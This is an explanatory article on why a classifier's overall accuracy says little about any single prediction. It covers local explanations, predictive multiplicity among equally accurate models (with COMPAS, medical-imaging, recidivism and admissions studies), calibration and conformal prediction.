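# Why a model's overall accuracy does not show how it treats one input, and how single predictions are explained

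## What a test score measures and what it leaves out about one input

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a scanned numeral as one of the ten digits, a chemical compound as "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic", or a loan applicant as "will repay" or "will default". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test inputs on which its prediction matches the recorded answer. A refused loan applicant or a doctor reading a scan is concerned with a single input. Because accuracy is an average over many inputs, even a high score does not show whether the prediction for that input is correct or why the model made it. A per-instance explanation, also called a local explanation, describes why the model gave its prediction for one input.

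A classifier takes in each input as a list of features, which are measured parts of the input such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or a word in a sentence. To train one, developers need examples with labels, which are the answers on record. They fit the model to some of these examples, the training set, and hold back the rest, the test set, for scoring. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern form of this practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the late 1980s, after decades of unmet promises from the field, DARPA adopted public data sets and scoring on unseen examples to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. On MNIST, a well-known test of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

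### Accuracy as an average

The calculation is simple. Each test input earns a mark of 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it does not, and accuracy is the mean of the marks. For a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same quantity the other way round, as an average error.

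The test score on these $n$ inputs estimates the probability that the model is right about a new input from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the estimate to hold: the test data must be independent of the model, so that no test example has leaked into training; the examples must be independent draws from one fixed population; and there must be enough of them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, gives the 95% confidence interval, the usual statistical margin around such a score, as 74% to 89% for a model with 83 right answers out of 100. With 10,000 questions, the interval would be only about 1.5 percentage points wide. The score would then be a very good estimate of the model's average accuracy, but it still wouldn't show whether the model is right about any one question.

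Averaging discards information by design. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) compares this to physics, where one can describe a fluid by its individual constituents or as a continuous field. The continuous description makes collective behaviour clearer but loses detail. If a model gets 90 of 100 test inputs right, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten inputs it could have got wrong, and all of them produce the same score.

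*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The 90% figure is a fair estimate of the chance of a correct answer for a face picked at random, but it may be far off once we know what the face looks like. The two subgroup rates are also averages, over smaller groups. The same article describes a breast cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed some cancers that all six had found.

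Equal average scores can hide different behaviour, even for the same kind of system. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at one question. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, gives an example in which a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether a logical argument is valid. The models' results on the table problems varied more from question to question, and less across attempts at the same question, than their results on the arguments. Whether a user gets a correct answer therefore depends more on the particular question for table problems, and more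 on chance differences between attempts for arguments.

### Four questions about one input

Suppose a lender's classifier scored 90 out of 100, and it predicts that a particular applicant will default. The score leaves at least four questions unanswered.

A test score does not show whether the model's prediction for a new applicant is right. There is no label yet to check the prediction against, and the applicant may belong to a part of the population where the model is much less than 90% accurate.

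The score also doesn't show whether an equally accurate model would make the same prediction. Two models can have the same score but make different mistakes, so a second classifier with 90 correct predictions might have predicted that this person would repay. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

The score also does not show which features produced the prediction. The formula only compares the model's output with the label, so a correct prediction scores 1 even if it depends on an irrelevant feature.

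Finally, accuracy does not show what would have changed the prediction, such as whether a slightly higher income would have been enough. Answering that requires the model's output on an altered input, which the test set might not contain, and accuracy is calculated only from outputs on the test inputs as they stand.

Later sections take up all four separately, because an answer to one does not carry over to the others. For example, a prediction can be right for a bad reason, and it can be wrong even when we know all the features behind it. Better reporting of test results would help with only some of the four. Burnell and colleagues ask developers to publish the score for every test input (one analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results). Anyone could use those scores to find the groups on which a model fails or, with the outputs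 as well, to compare two models case by case, but they still wouldn't know which features led to an output.

### The ensemble view and what it cancels

A global explanation, which describes what the model does over all its inputs taken together, is not enough to fill that gap. The most common kind ranks features by their overall importance. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) gave an early and clear explanation of the problem in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Practitioners at the time relied on feature selection, a family of procedures that find which features a model needs to do well across the training set. Baehrens and colleagues call the result an "ensemble view". It gives a coarse impression of how useful each feature is in general, but it can miss local peculiarities, for instance because opposite effects cancel.

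Their simplest example has two features and two classes. The points of one class fill a right-angled triangle, and the points of the other class lie around it. Feature selection correctly finds that both features matter equally, since neither alone can separate the two classes. But the class of a single point can depend mostly on one feature. Suppose the triangle's corners are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0.02, 0.4) is just inside the vertical edge. A small step to the left takes it out of the triangle and a small step up or down does not, so the horizontal feature determines the class almost alone here. At (0.4, 0.02), just above the bottom edge, the vertical feature does. Both features contribute only along the sloping side and at the corners. The finding that both matter equally is therefore true of the data set as a whole but wrong for points along two of the three edges.

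The other illustration uses a data set of 150 iris flowers from three species, with the length and width of the sepals and petals as features. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 of the flowers to tell *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, *setosa* and *virginica*, which they treated as one class. It made 4 mistakes on the remaining 50, an accuracy of 92%. Using a smoother model that closely imitated the classifier, they then computed which small changes in each test flower's measurements would most affect the prediction. Petal length and width together mattered most, but the explanations for *setosa* and *virginica* pointed in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones.

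Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose that slightly larger petals raise the model's probability of "not *versicolor*" by 0.2 for a typical *virginica* and lower it by 0.2 for a typical *setosa*. Over equal numbers of the two, the average effect is zero, so petal size looks irrelevant even though it is the most informative thing about these flowers. An analyst can avoid this mistake by averaging the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs. That average shows that petal size is important, but not whether larger petals raise or lower the probability for a given flower, which is most of the explanation for that flower. Ignoring signs doesn't help in the triangle, because the effects there don't have opposite signs. The average there mixes places where one feature matters with places where the other does.

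Toy examples show only that the overall view may fail, but Baehrens and colleagues also found a case in real chemistry. They trained a model to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using 2,000 compounds for training and 4,512 for testing, with each compound represented by counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they averaged each substructure's local influence over the test set, nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top. One of the nine was the epoxide group. It pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic" for almost all epoxide-containing compounds outside the steroid family, but its influence was slightly below zero for almost all epoxide-containing steroids. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect of epoxides, so the exception reflected real chemistry rather than a quirk of the method. A chemist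 who relied on the general ranking to judge one of these steroids would have wrongly blamed the epoxide group. This is only one confirmed exception. The data hinted at a second, for the aliphatic nitrosamine group, which the researchers had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

A global explanation need not be a single ranking of features. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) built an artificial data set in which only feature A separates the classes in one half of the cases, and only feature B does in the other half. A small neural network reached 99% accuracy on it. A single ranking for all cases would have put A and B about level. Their method instead groups similar per-instance explanations. On 2,000 test cases it recovered the two halves, with a weight of 0.93 on A in a group of 953 cases and a weight of 0.95 on B in a group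 of 1,047. The complaint about the ensemble view therefore applies to a single ranking for all inputs, and with less force to global explanations that distinguish groups. But the method still needs per-instance explanations, and it describes every case in a group by the group's most central member.

### Earlier work, and some terms

In their 2009 paper, Baehrens and colleagues list several earlier methods for explaining single predictions, although their abstract names decision trees as the only method then capable of it. (A decision tree applies a sequence of simple tests to the features, so the tests an input passed through explain its prediction.) One of the earlier papers, Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko's *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (2008), compared a model's prediction for an input with its prediction when some of the features were missing, for several types of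 classifier, including neural networks. Suermondt had used a similar idea in 1992 for expert systems based on probabilities, measuring how far a conclusion shifts when a piece of evidence is left out. The 2009 paper added a way to consider changes to any combination of features at once, and presented the argument about averages in a form that is easy to check.

For Baehrens and colleagues, an explanation concerns the label the model gave, whether or not that label is true, so one can ask for an explanation even when the model's error rate is high. Several of the field's standard terms depend on this separation of explanation from correctness. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes post-hoc methods, which explain a fixed, already trained model that was not built to be readable, from models with a built-in part that produces explanations. A post-hoc method leaves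 the predictions unchanged, while a built-in explainer usually trains together with the rest of the model and so can change them, for better or worse. Camburu also describes a way to get from a global explanation to an explanation for one input, which is to train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the whole network and then consult it about that input. However, a readable model can hardly reproduce every irregularity of a complicated one, and the input may be one of the irregular cases.

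The most important of these terms is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. A plausible explanation sounds like a good reason to a person, but it may not be faithful. Suppose a model correctly judges that "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park", and explains that a woman is a person. The argument is sound and anyone would accept it, but that is no evidence either way about whether the model used it. Camburu points out that unfaithful explanations can do harm by leading people to trust a dangerous model or reject a reliable one.

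Most existing methods produce feature attributions, which score each feature's contribution to the prediction. Some compute the scores from gradients or by passing relevance back through a network, and others, such as LIME and Shapley values, by altering the input. Other kinds of methods identify a small set of features that suffices for the prediction, a change to the input that would have reversed it, influential training examples, or the role of a concept that a person has defined. Language models can also write an explanation in ordinary language.

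## How equally accurate models decide the same case differently

How often two equally accurate models disagree (their predictive multiplicity) depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If two of a lender's models are each wrong about 10 of the same 100 applicants, they agree about everyone when they make the same 10 mistakes, and disagree about 20 applicants when they share none.

In practice there are far more than two candidates. Developers choose the training data, the type of model and many settings. Training also often uses random numbers, so rerunning it with a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) gives a somewhat different model. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. The Rashomon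 set is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy lies within a small tolerance of the best. Breiman mainly worried that equally accurate models can give different explanations. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun instead proposed two ways to count the individual predictions that differ within the set.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

The starting point is a baseline model $h_0$, the one a developer would normally deploy. Let $\hat{R}(h)$ be the error rate of a model $h$, meaning the share of the $n$ training examples it gets wrong. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

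$$S_\epsilon = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(h) \le \hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the kind of model under consideration. Marx and colleagues worked with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They usually set the tolerance above zero, because a model that is slightly worse on the training data may turn out to be the better one on new cases.

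Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single other model from the set. In symbols,

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

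The formulas for ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in where the maximum is taken. Ambiguity allows a different conflicting model for each person, while discrepancy counts only the conflicts produced by a single model, so discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity.

Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 points and two features, each of which is 0 or 1. There are 25 points at each corner of a square. The points at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are positive, and those at (0, 0) and (1, 1) are negative. A linear classifier divides the square with a straight line, and no straight line puts the two positive corners on one side and the two negative corners on the other. The best it can do is to get three corners right, for an accuracy of 75%. Four classifiers, A to D, achieve this, and each is wrong about a different corner:

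| Corner | True label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

Any two of these classifiers disagree at exactly two corners, so they differ on 50 of the 100 points, and discrepancy is 50%. At every corner, one of the four classifiers contradicts the other three, so every prediction depends on the choice of classifier, and ambiguity is 100%. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between them, because all four would still be right three times out of four. Switching to a decision tree that tests first one feature and then the other would remove the conflict, because it gets all 100 points right. Predictive multiplicity therefore depends partly on the kind of model the developer chooses.

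The error rate limits how large discrepancy can be. With two classes, two models disagree about an input only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than their error rates added together. The baseline's error rate is $\hat{R}(h_0)$ and the other model's is at most $\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon$, which gives

$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2\hat{R}(h_0) + \epsilon.$$

If the baseline has an error rate of 5% and the tolerance is 1%, discrepancy is at most 11%. Out of 1,000 people, the baseline is wrong about 50 and the other model about 60 at most, and they disagree about 110 people only if they are never wrong about the same person. The four classifiers above reach the upper bound, since each has an error rate of 25% and their discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity can be much higher than this bound because each model in the set may reverse the predictions for different people.

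### Conflicts in criminal-justice data

Marx and colleagues measured both quantities on eight data sets about defendants and released prisoners in the United States. One was the data the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 on COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The researchers trained their own linear classifiers to predict whether a person would be arrested again, and did not study COMPAS itself. The best classifier was wrong about 32.7% of the training cases and 33.4% of the test cases.

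For each person in the training data, an optimisation program searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction for that person. The person counted as ambiguous if that classifier's error rate was within a set tolerance of the baseline's. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44%, the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one model within the tolerance. One person whom the baseline predicted would be arrested again got the opposite prediction from a classifier with the same training and test error to one decimal place. Discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that the developer could change by switching to a single model within the tolerance, was 17%. This was far below its theoretical limit of about 66%, so the models made many of the same mistakes.

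Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% at the same tolerance. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American people and 37.2% for white people.

Adding a second criterion does not always single out one model. Marx and colleagues looked for models on the COMPAS data with similar accuracy for African-American people and everyone else, and 102 competing models were also within one percentage point of the best on that criterion.

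These figures depend on a thorough search. When the researchers instead trained 1,100 ordinary logistic regression models (a standard type of linear classifier) with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same COMPAS data. A developer who tries some alternative models and finds few conflicts may therefore have missed many others.

Counting changed yes-or-no answers also misses some conflicts. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extends both measures to models that output a probability. In one example, two models perform almost equally well and give the same yes-or-no answer for all 400 points, but one puts a particular point's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. If that point were a loan applicant, a lender who sets interest rates by estimated risk would offer very different rates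 under the two models. In experiments on artificial data, the conflicts were most common for unusual cases near the boundary between the classes, and for minority groups.

### How often models agree about one person

Ambiguity is a worst-case measure. A person counts as ambiguous if just one model in the Rashomon set gives them a different prediction from the baseline's, even if every other model gives the same prediction as the baseline. The 44% for COMPAS therefore doesn't measure how likely another reasonable model is to give a person a different prediction.

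Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured something closer to that. They trained many models with the same procedure, each on a slightly different version of the training set, which they made by drawing examples from it at random with replacement (a method known as bootstrapping). The self-consistency of a case is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, give it the same prediction. If $B$ models include $B_0$ that predict one class and $B_1$ that predict the other, then

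$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

The fraction is the share of model pairs that disagree. When 100 models split 50 to 50, the fraction is $2 \times 50 \times 50 / (100 \times 99)$, or about 0.505, so self-consistency is about 0.495. This is the lowest possible value for 100 models, and the prediction is then as arbitrary as a coin toss. A split of 82 to 18 gives a self-consistency of about 0.70, and full agreement gives 1.

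Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, on the COMPAS data. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, which means their outcome depended almost entirely on which examples happened to be in the training set. Self-consistency varies a good deal between data sets. On Old Adult, another common benchmark, it was above 0.9 for most test cases.

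Cooper and colleagues kept every model that the procedure produced, whereas a Rashomon set includes only models with nearly equal accuracy. Some of the disagreement in this study may therefore come from less accurate models. But a developer who trains once and deploys the result has also drawn one model from this kind of unfiltered pool.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a similar measure and do select for accuracy. Their conflict ratio is the share of models in the Rashomon set that give the less common prediction for a person:

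$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_0(x), n_1(x)\}}{n_0(x) + n_1(x)},$$

where $n_0(x)$ and $n_1(x)$ are the numbers of models that predict each class. If 170 of 200 models would approve an applicant and 30 would refuse, the conflict ratio is 0.15. It ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. For a given pool of models, it ranks people in the same order as self-consistency does. Neither measure needs the true label, so a lender can calculate it for a new applicant before deciding. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest it as one way to meet the EU AI Act's call for information about a system's performance for "specific persons".

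They also use the conflict ratio to make ambiguity less dependent on a single outlying model. Their $\delta$-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen threshold $\delta$. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary ambiguity, while a threshold of 0.4 counts only people on whom the models split almost evenly.

Estimates of the conflict ratio depend on which models are compared, and Frohnapfel and colleagues tested several ways of building the pool. They created artificial data in which half the points came from two clusters that overlapped completely and had opposite labels. No model can predict those labels better than chance, so the true conflict ratio is 0.5 for these points and 0 everywhere else. The researchers first trained 10,000 decision trees with varied settings on one fixed sample of 8,000 points. The trees' predictions in the overlapping region were so similar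 that the estimated conflict ratio was far too low. A pool of just 200 trees, each trained on 800 points drawn at random from that sample, gave a much more accurate estimate. Varying the training data thus matters more than training a large number of models, and tests on predicting employment from US census survey data supported the same conclusion. However, the tolerance in these experiments was ten percentage points, so a tree with 68% accuracy counted as comparable to one with 78%. The COMPAS study used a tolerance of one point, and a looser tolerance can add models to the set but never remove them.

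### Medical images

Neural networks have many more adjustable numbers than linear classifiers, and nobody can search their whole Rashomon set. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues sampled it by repeated training in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). They used five sets of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each set, they took four types of network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, replaced the last layer with random numbers, and trained the whole network on the medical images. They repeated this 50 times for each of the 20 combinations of image set and network type, changing only the random numbers in the last layer, which produced 1,000 models. They trained 500 more to study the effect of network size.

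An image counted as unstable if the 50 models did not all give it the same diagnosis. The share of images (not patients) that were unstable ranged from 1.2%, for one type of network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. A random pair of models disagreed much less often, on about 0.4% of the blood-cell images and about 11% of the ultrasounds. A hospital that replaced one ultrasound model with another would therefore see about one diagnosis in nine change, not half. The two measures differ in the same way as ambiguity and self-consistency.

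The 50% figure also needs some caution because the ultrasound test set has only 156 images. Lockfisch and colleagues treated two models as equally good when the confidence intervals around their accuracies overlapped. This criterion distinguished only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group. But with so few images, the intervals are very wide. In the ultrasound group with 50% unstable images, the best model had an error rate of 7.1%, and the criterion would have counted a model with an error rate of 17% as equally good. A stricter test, which compares two models on the images where they differ, separated more of them. For one type of network on the CT scans, only 12% of the other models were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. Still, every group contained some models that neither test could distinguish from the best.

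The study may also understate the conflict, because all 50 models in a group were trained on the same images and started from the same network except for the last layer. In experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues, models with the same training data were too much alike, though those models were decision trees and the effect may be smaller for neural networks.

A larger network could make conflicting predictions more or less common. It can fit more complicated patterns, and earlier theoretical work by Black, Raghavan and Barocas suggested that greater complexity would lead to more conflicting predictions. But it may also make fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues compared two sizes of one network, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million adjustable numbers. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate,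 and the share of stable images rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three sets, accuracy and stability hardly changed. Size therefore seems to help only where it improves accuracy. Even then, some images that all the small networks had diagnosed correctly became unstable with the large ones, so some patients would get a less reliable diagnosis from the more accurate model.

### Ensembles that abstain

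An ensemble is a group of models that produces one prediction, usually the most common one among its members. This removes some of the chance variation between single models, but it doesn't help when 101 models split 51 to 50 on a person's case, because a newly trained group could easily split the other way.

Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain, or give no prediction, when self-consistency is below a chosen level. They used 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree. A person or some other procedure then has to decide those cases. With random forests on the COMPAS data, the ensemble would abstain on almost half of the test cases.

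Predictions would also have been least reliable in the cases the ensemble left open. On Old Adult, single random forests had an average error rate of 17%. The ensemble's error rate was 8% on the cases it decided and would have been close to 40% on those it left open. Cooper and colleagues also tried a version in which each member is itself an ensemble. It abstained less often, but its error rate on the cases it decided was 14%. The threshold for leaving a case open should depend on how many open cases an institution can handle and how serious an error would be.

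Lockfisch and colleagues applied a stricter rule to the medical images, under which an ensemble gives a diagnosis only if all its members agree. They compared ensembles of two, five and ten models. For one type of network on retinal scans, two single models agreed on 94.6% of the images, while two ensembles of ten agreed on 96.2% of the images that both diagnosed. Agreement also rose for most other combinations of network and image type, but it fell for two types of network on breast ultrasounds, in one case from 90.0% to 87.9%.

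A more basic limit of abstention is that it cannot catch errors all the models share, because an ensemble abstains only when its models disagree. On some X-rays, all the models made the same mistake, and a doctor may find such a unanimous diagnosis especially trustworthy. Full agreement shows only that the choice of model did not affect the prediction.

### Agreement above the worst case

Equally accurate models sometimes disagree less than they did on the COMPAS data. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They assembled data on about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019 and trained simple scoring models, in which each feature adds a whole number of points. Their pool contained 78 models of similar accuracy. Two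 models chosen at random from the pool had a 91% chance of giving the same prediction for a random person among the 1,881 released in 2019.

To put this in perspective, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest average agreement that a pool can have. If $K$ models have an average error rate $L$, then on average $\mu = KL$ of them are wrong about a case. Agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread over the cases as evenly as possible, and then the average self-consistency is

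$$1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - d(1-d)}{K(K-1)/2},$$

where $d$ is the fractional part of $\mu$. For 78 models with an error rate of 35%, which is about the test error of the first scoring models that Singh and Castillo trained, the formula gives 54%. The observed 91% is far above that, so the models must have made mostly the same mistakes. This was not because they were near copies of each other. The points they gave to individual features varied widely, and most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

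The contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it first appears. In Catalonia, all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people, so at least one model gave a different answer for about 30%, compared with 44% ambiguity on COMPAS. The COMPAS figure comes from searching for a conflicting model for each person, and a similar search in Catalonia might well have found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo mention another possible reason for the high agreement. They only accepted models in which a risk factor could never lower the score and error rates were similar across groups, which ruled out many models that a search based on accuracy alone would have included. If that is the explanation, developers can reduce predictive multiplicity by building well-founded requirements into the model.

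For the people who remained in dispute, Singh and Castillo suggest using the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On the people released in 2019, this rule was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the single scoring models. It wrongly labelled fewer people as future reoffenders (27.8% of those who did not reoffend, down from 43.0%), but it missed more of those who did reoffend (31.1%, up from 17.0%). Part of the gain in accuracy arises because only 29% of this group reoffended, so a rule that leans towards low risk is right more often. Unlike abstention, the rule gives everyone a prediction, but it only makes sense where people agree on which mistake is worse.

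### Whether the conflicts reach human decisions

In many settings a model only advises, and a person decides. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether disagreement between models still affects the outcome in such settings. They ran a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission from the same features, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models had performed about equally well in earlier tests. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, generated by one of the two models, chosen at random.

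The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average difference over all applicants was about 1.5 points. But when the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. There was also no consistent pattern among applicants whose two scores were further apart.

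The result is good evidence that the officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference. The university admitted 5.4% of applicants, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. At the upper end, a lucky draw would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The setting also matters, because the officers read recommendation letters that the models did not have, and no application advanced or failed because of its score alone. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores. And where a system decides without a human reviewer, any conflict between models directly affects the outcome.

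### Language models

Researchers found the same pattern in earlier language models. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that developers train on general text and then fine-tune, or train further, for a particular task. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two copies of a medium-sized BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning gave different answers to about 8% of the questions, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

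A difference between two single models may be chance, so it is hard to tell from them whether a larger model is better on a particular question. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained 50 models of each size and calculated how often each size got each question right. The largest size was about 10 percentage points more accurate overall than the smallest, but it did worse on at least 4% of the questions. Some, but not all, of these questions had wrong or debatable labels. *Predicting on the Edge* (Narayan, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in T5, another language model. The larger versions improved mainly on examples where the smallest was uncertain, and did slightly worse on some of the others. For recognising toxic comments, the best approach was to use the smallest model for most comments and pass only those it was least certain about to the largest. Passing on 15% of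 comments was enough to beat the largest model alone.

Once trained, each of these models always gave the same answer to the same question. Current language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a single model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. The statistical model of Keller and colleagues separates this variation across repeated attempts from variation between questions.

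## Why a confidence score is also an average

Most classifiers can attach a probability to each prediction. A lender's model might give an applicant a 30% chance of defaulting. Accuracy describes the whole test set, while this probability concerns one applicant. But nobody can check it against her case alone, because her loan will have a single outcome, either default or repayment. Developers have to check such probabilities over groups of cases, so the result is an average, as accuracy is.

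### Calibration

The usual check is calibration, which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1982 as a test of forecasts. A model $f$ is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability $p$, the outcome occurs in a share $p$ of them:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that the model uses.}$$

Researchers sort the predictions into bands, such as 50% to 59%, and compare the average probability in each band with the share of its cases in which the outcome occurred. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

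A model can pass this test without telling anyone apart. If 30% of borrowers default and a model gives every borrower a 30% chance of defaulting, it is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that gives 100% to everyone who will default and 0% to everyone else. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 or 0), does distinguish them:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

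The model that always gives 30% has a Brier score of $0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$, and the perfect model scores 0. Another measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that a random defaulter is given a higher probability than a random repayer, with ties counting as one half, so the constant model gets 0.5 and the perfect one gets 1. Both measures are also averages over many borrowers.

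### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction takes a model's probabilities, which may be unreliable, and produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital's model gives probabilities for ten diagnoses, and the hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

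1. The hospital takes 500 labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the 500 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 451st, because $501 \times 0.9 = 450.9$, rounded up, is 451. Call this value $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives 20% or more.

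If the new patient comes from the same population as the 500, their score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest 451 with a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%, and in exactly those cases the set contains the right diagnosis. For $n$ held-out cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the guarantee (ignoring ties between scores) is

$$1 - \alpha \le \Pr(Y \in C(X)) \le 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

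where $C(X)$ is the set of labels for input $X$. It holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce large and unhelpful sets.

The probability in this guarantee is an average over patients, and also over the held-out cases the hospital might have drawn. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of the common cases (846 patients) and 54% of the rare ones (54 patients), overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, the promised 90%. A patient with the rare form who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the chance that their set contains the right diagnosis. In a more extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, coverage is 100% for nine-tenths of the population and 0% for the rest.

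Overall coverage puts some limit on how many inputs can have low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at least a share $1 - \delta$ of inputs have coverage of at least $1 - \alpha/\delta$. With a 90% target ($\alpha = 0.1$), at least half of all patients have coverage of 80% or more, and at least four-fifths have coverage of 50% or more. For nine-tenths of patients the bound is 0%, which is uninformative. It could not be higher, because overall coverage can still be 90% when slightly more than a tenth of patients have coverage close to 0%.

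### Why coverage for each input is out of reach

Ideally the sets would have 90% coverage for every input. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. An input with precise measurements practically never recurs. The hospital's records contain no other patient with exactly the same values, so for each of the ten diagnoses, the records are compatible with a population in which patients with these values have that diagnosis. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in every such population must include each diagnosis at least 90% of the time. Its sets contain at least nine of the ten on average, so the doctor learns almost nothing from them.

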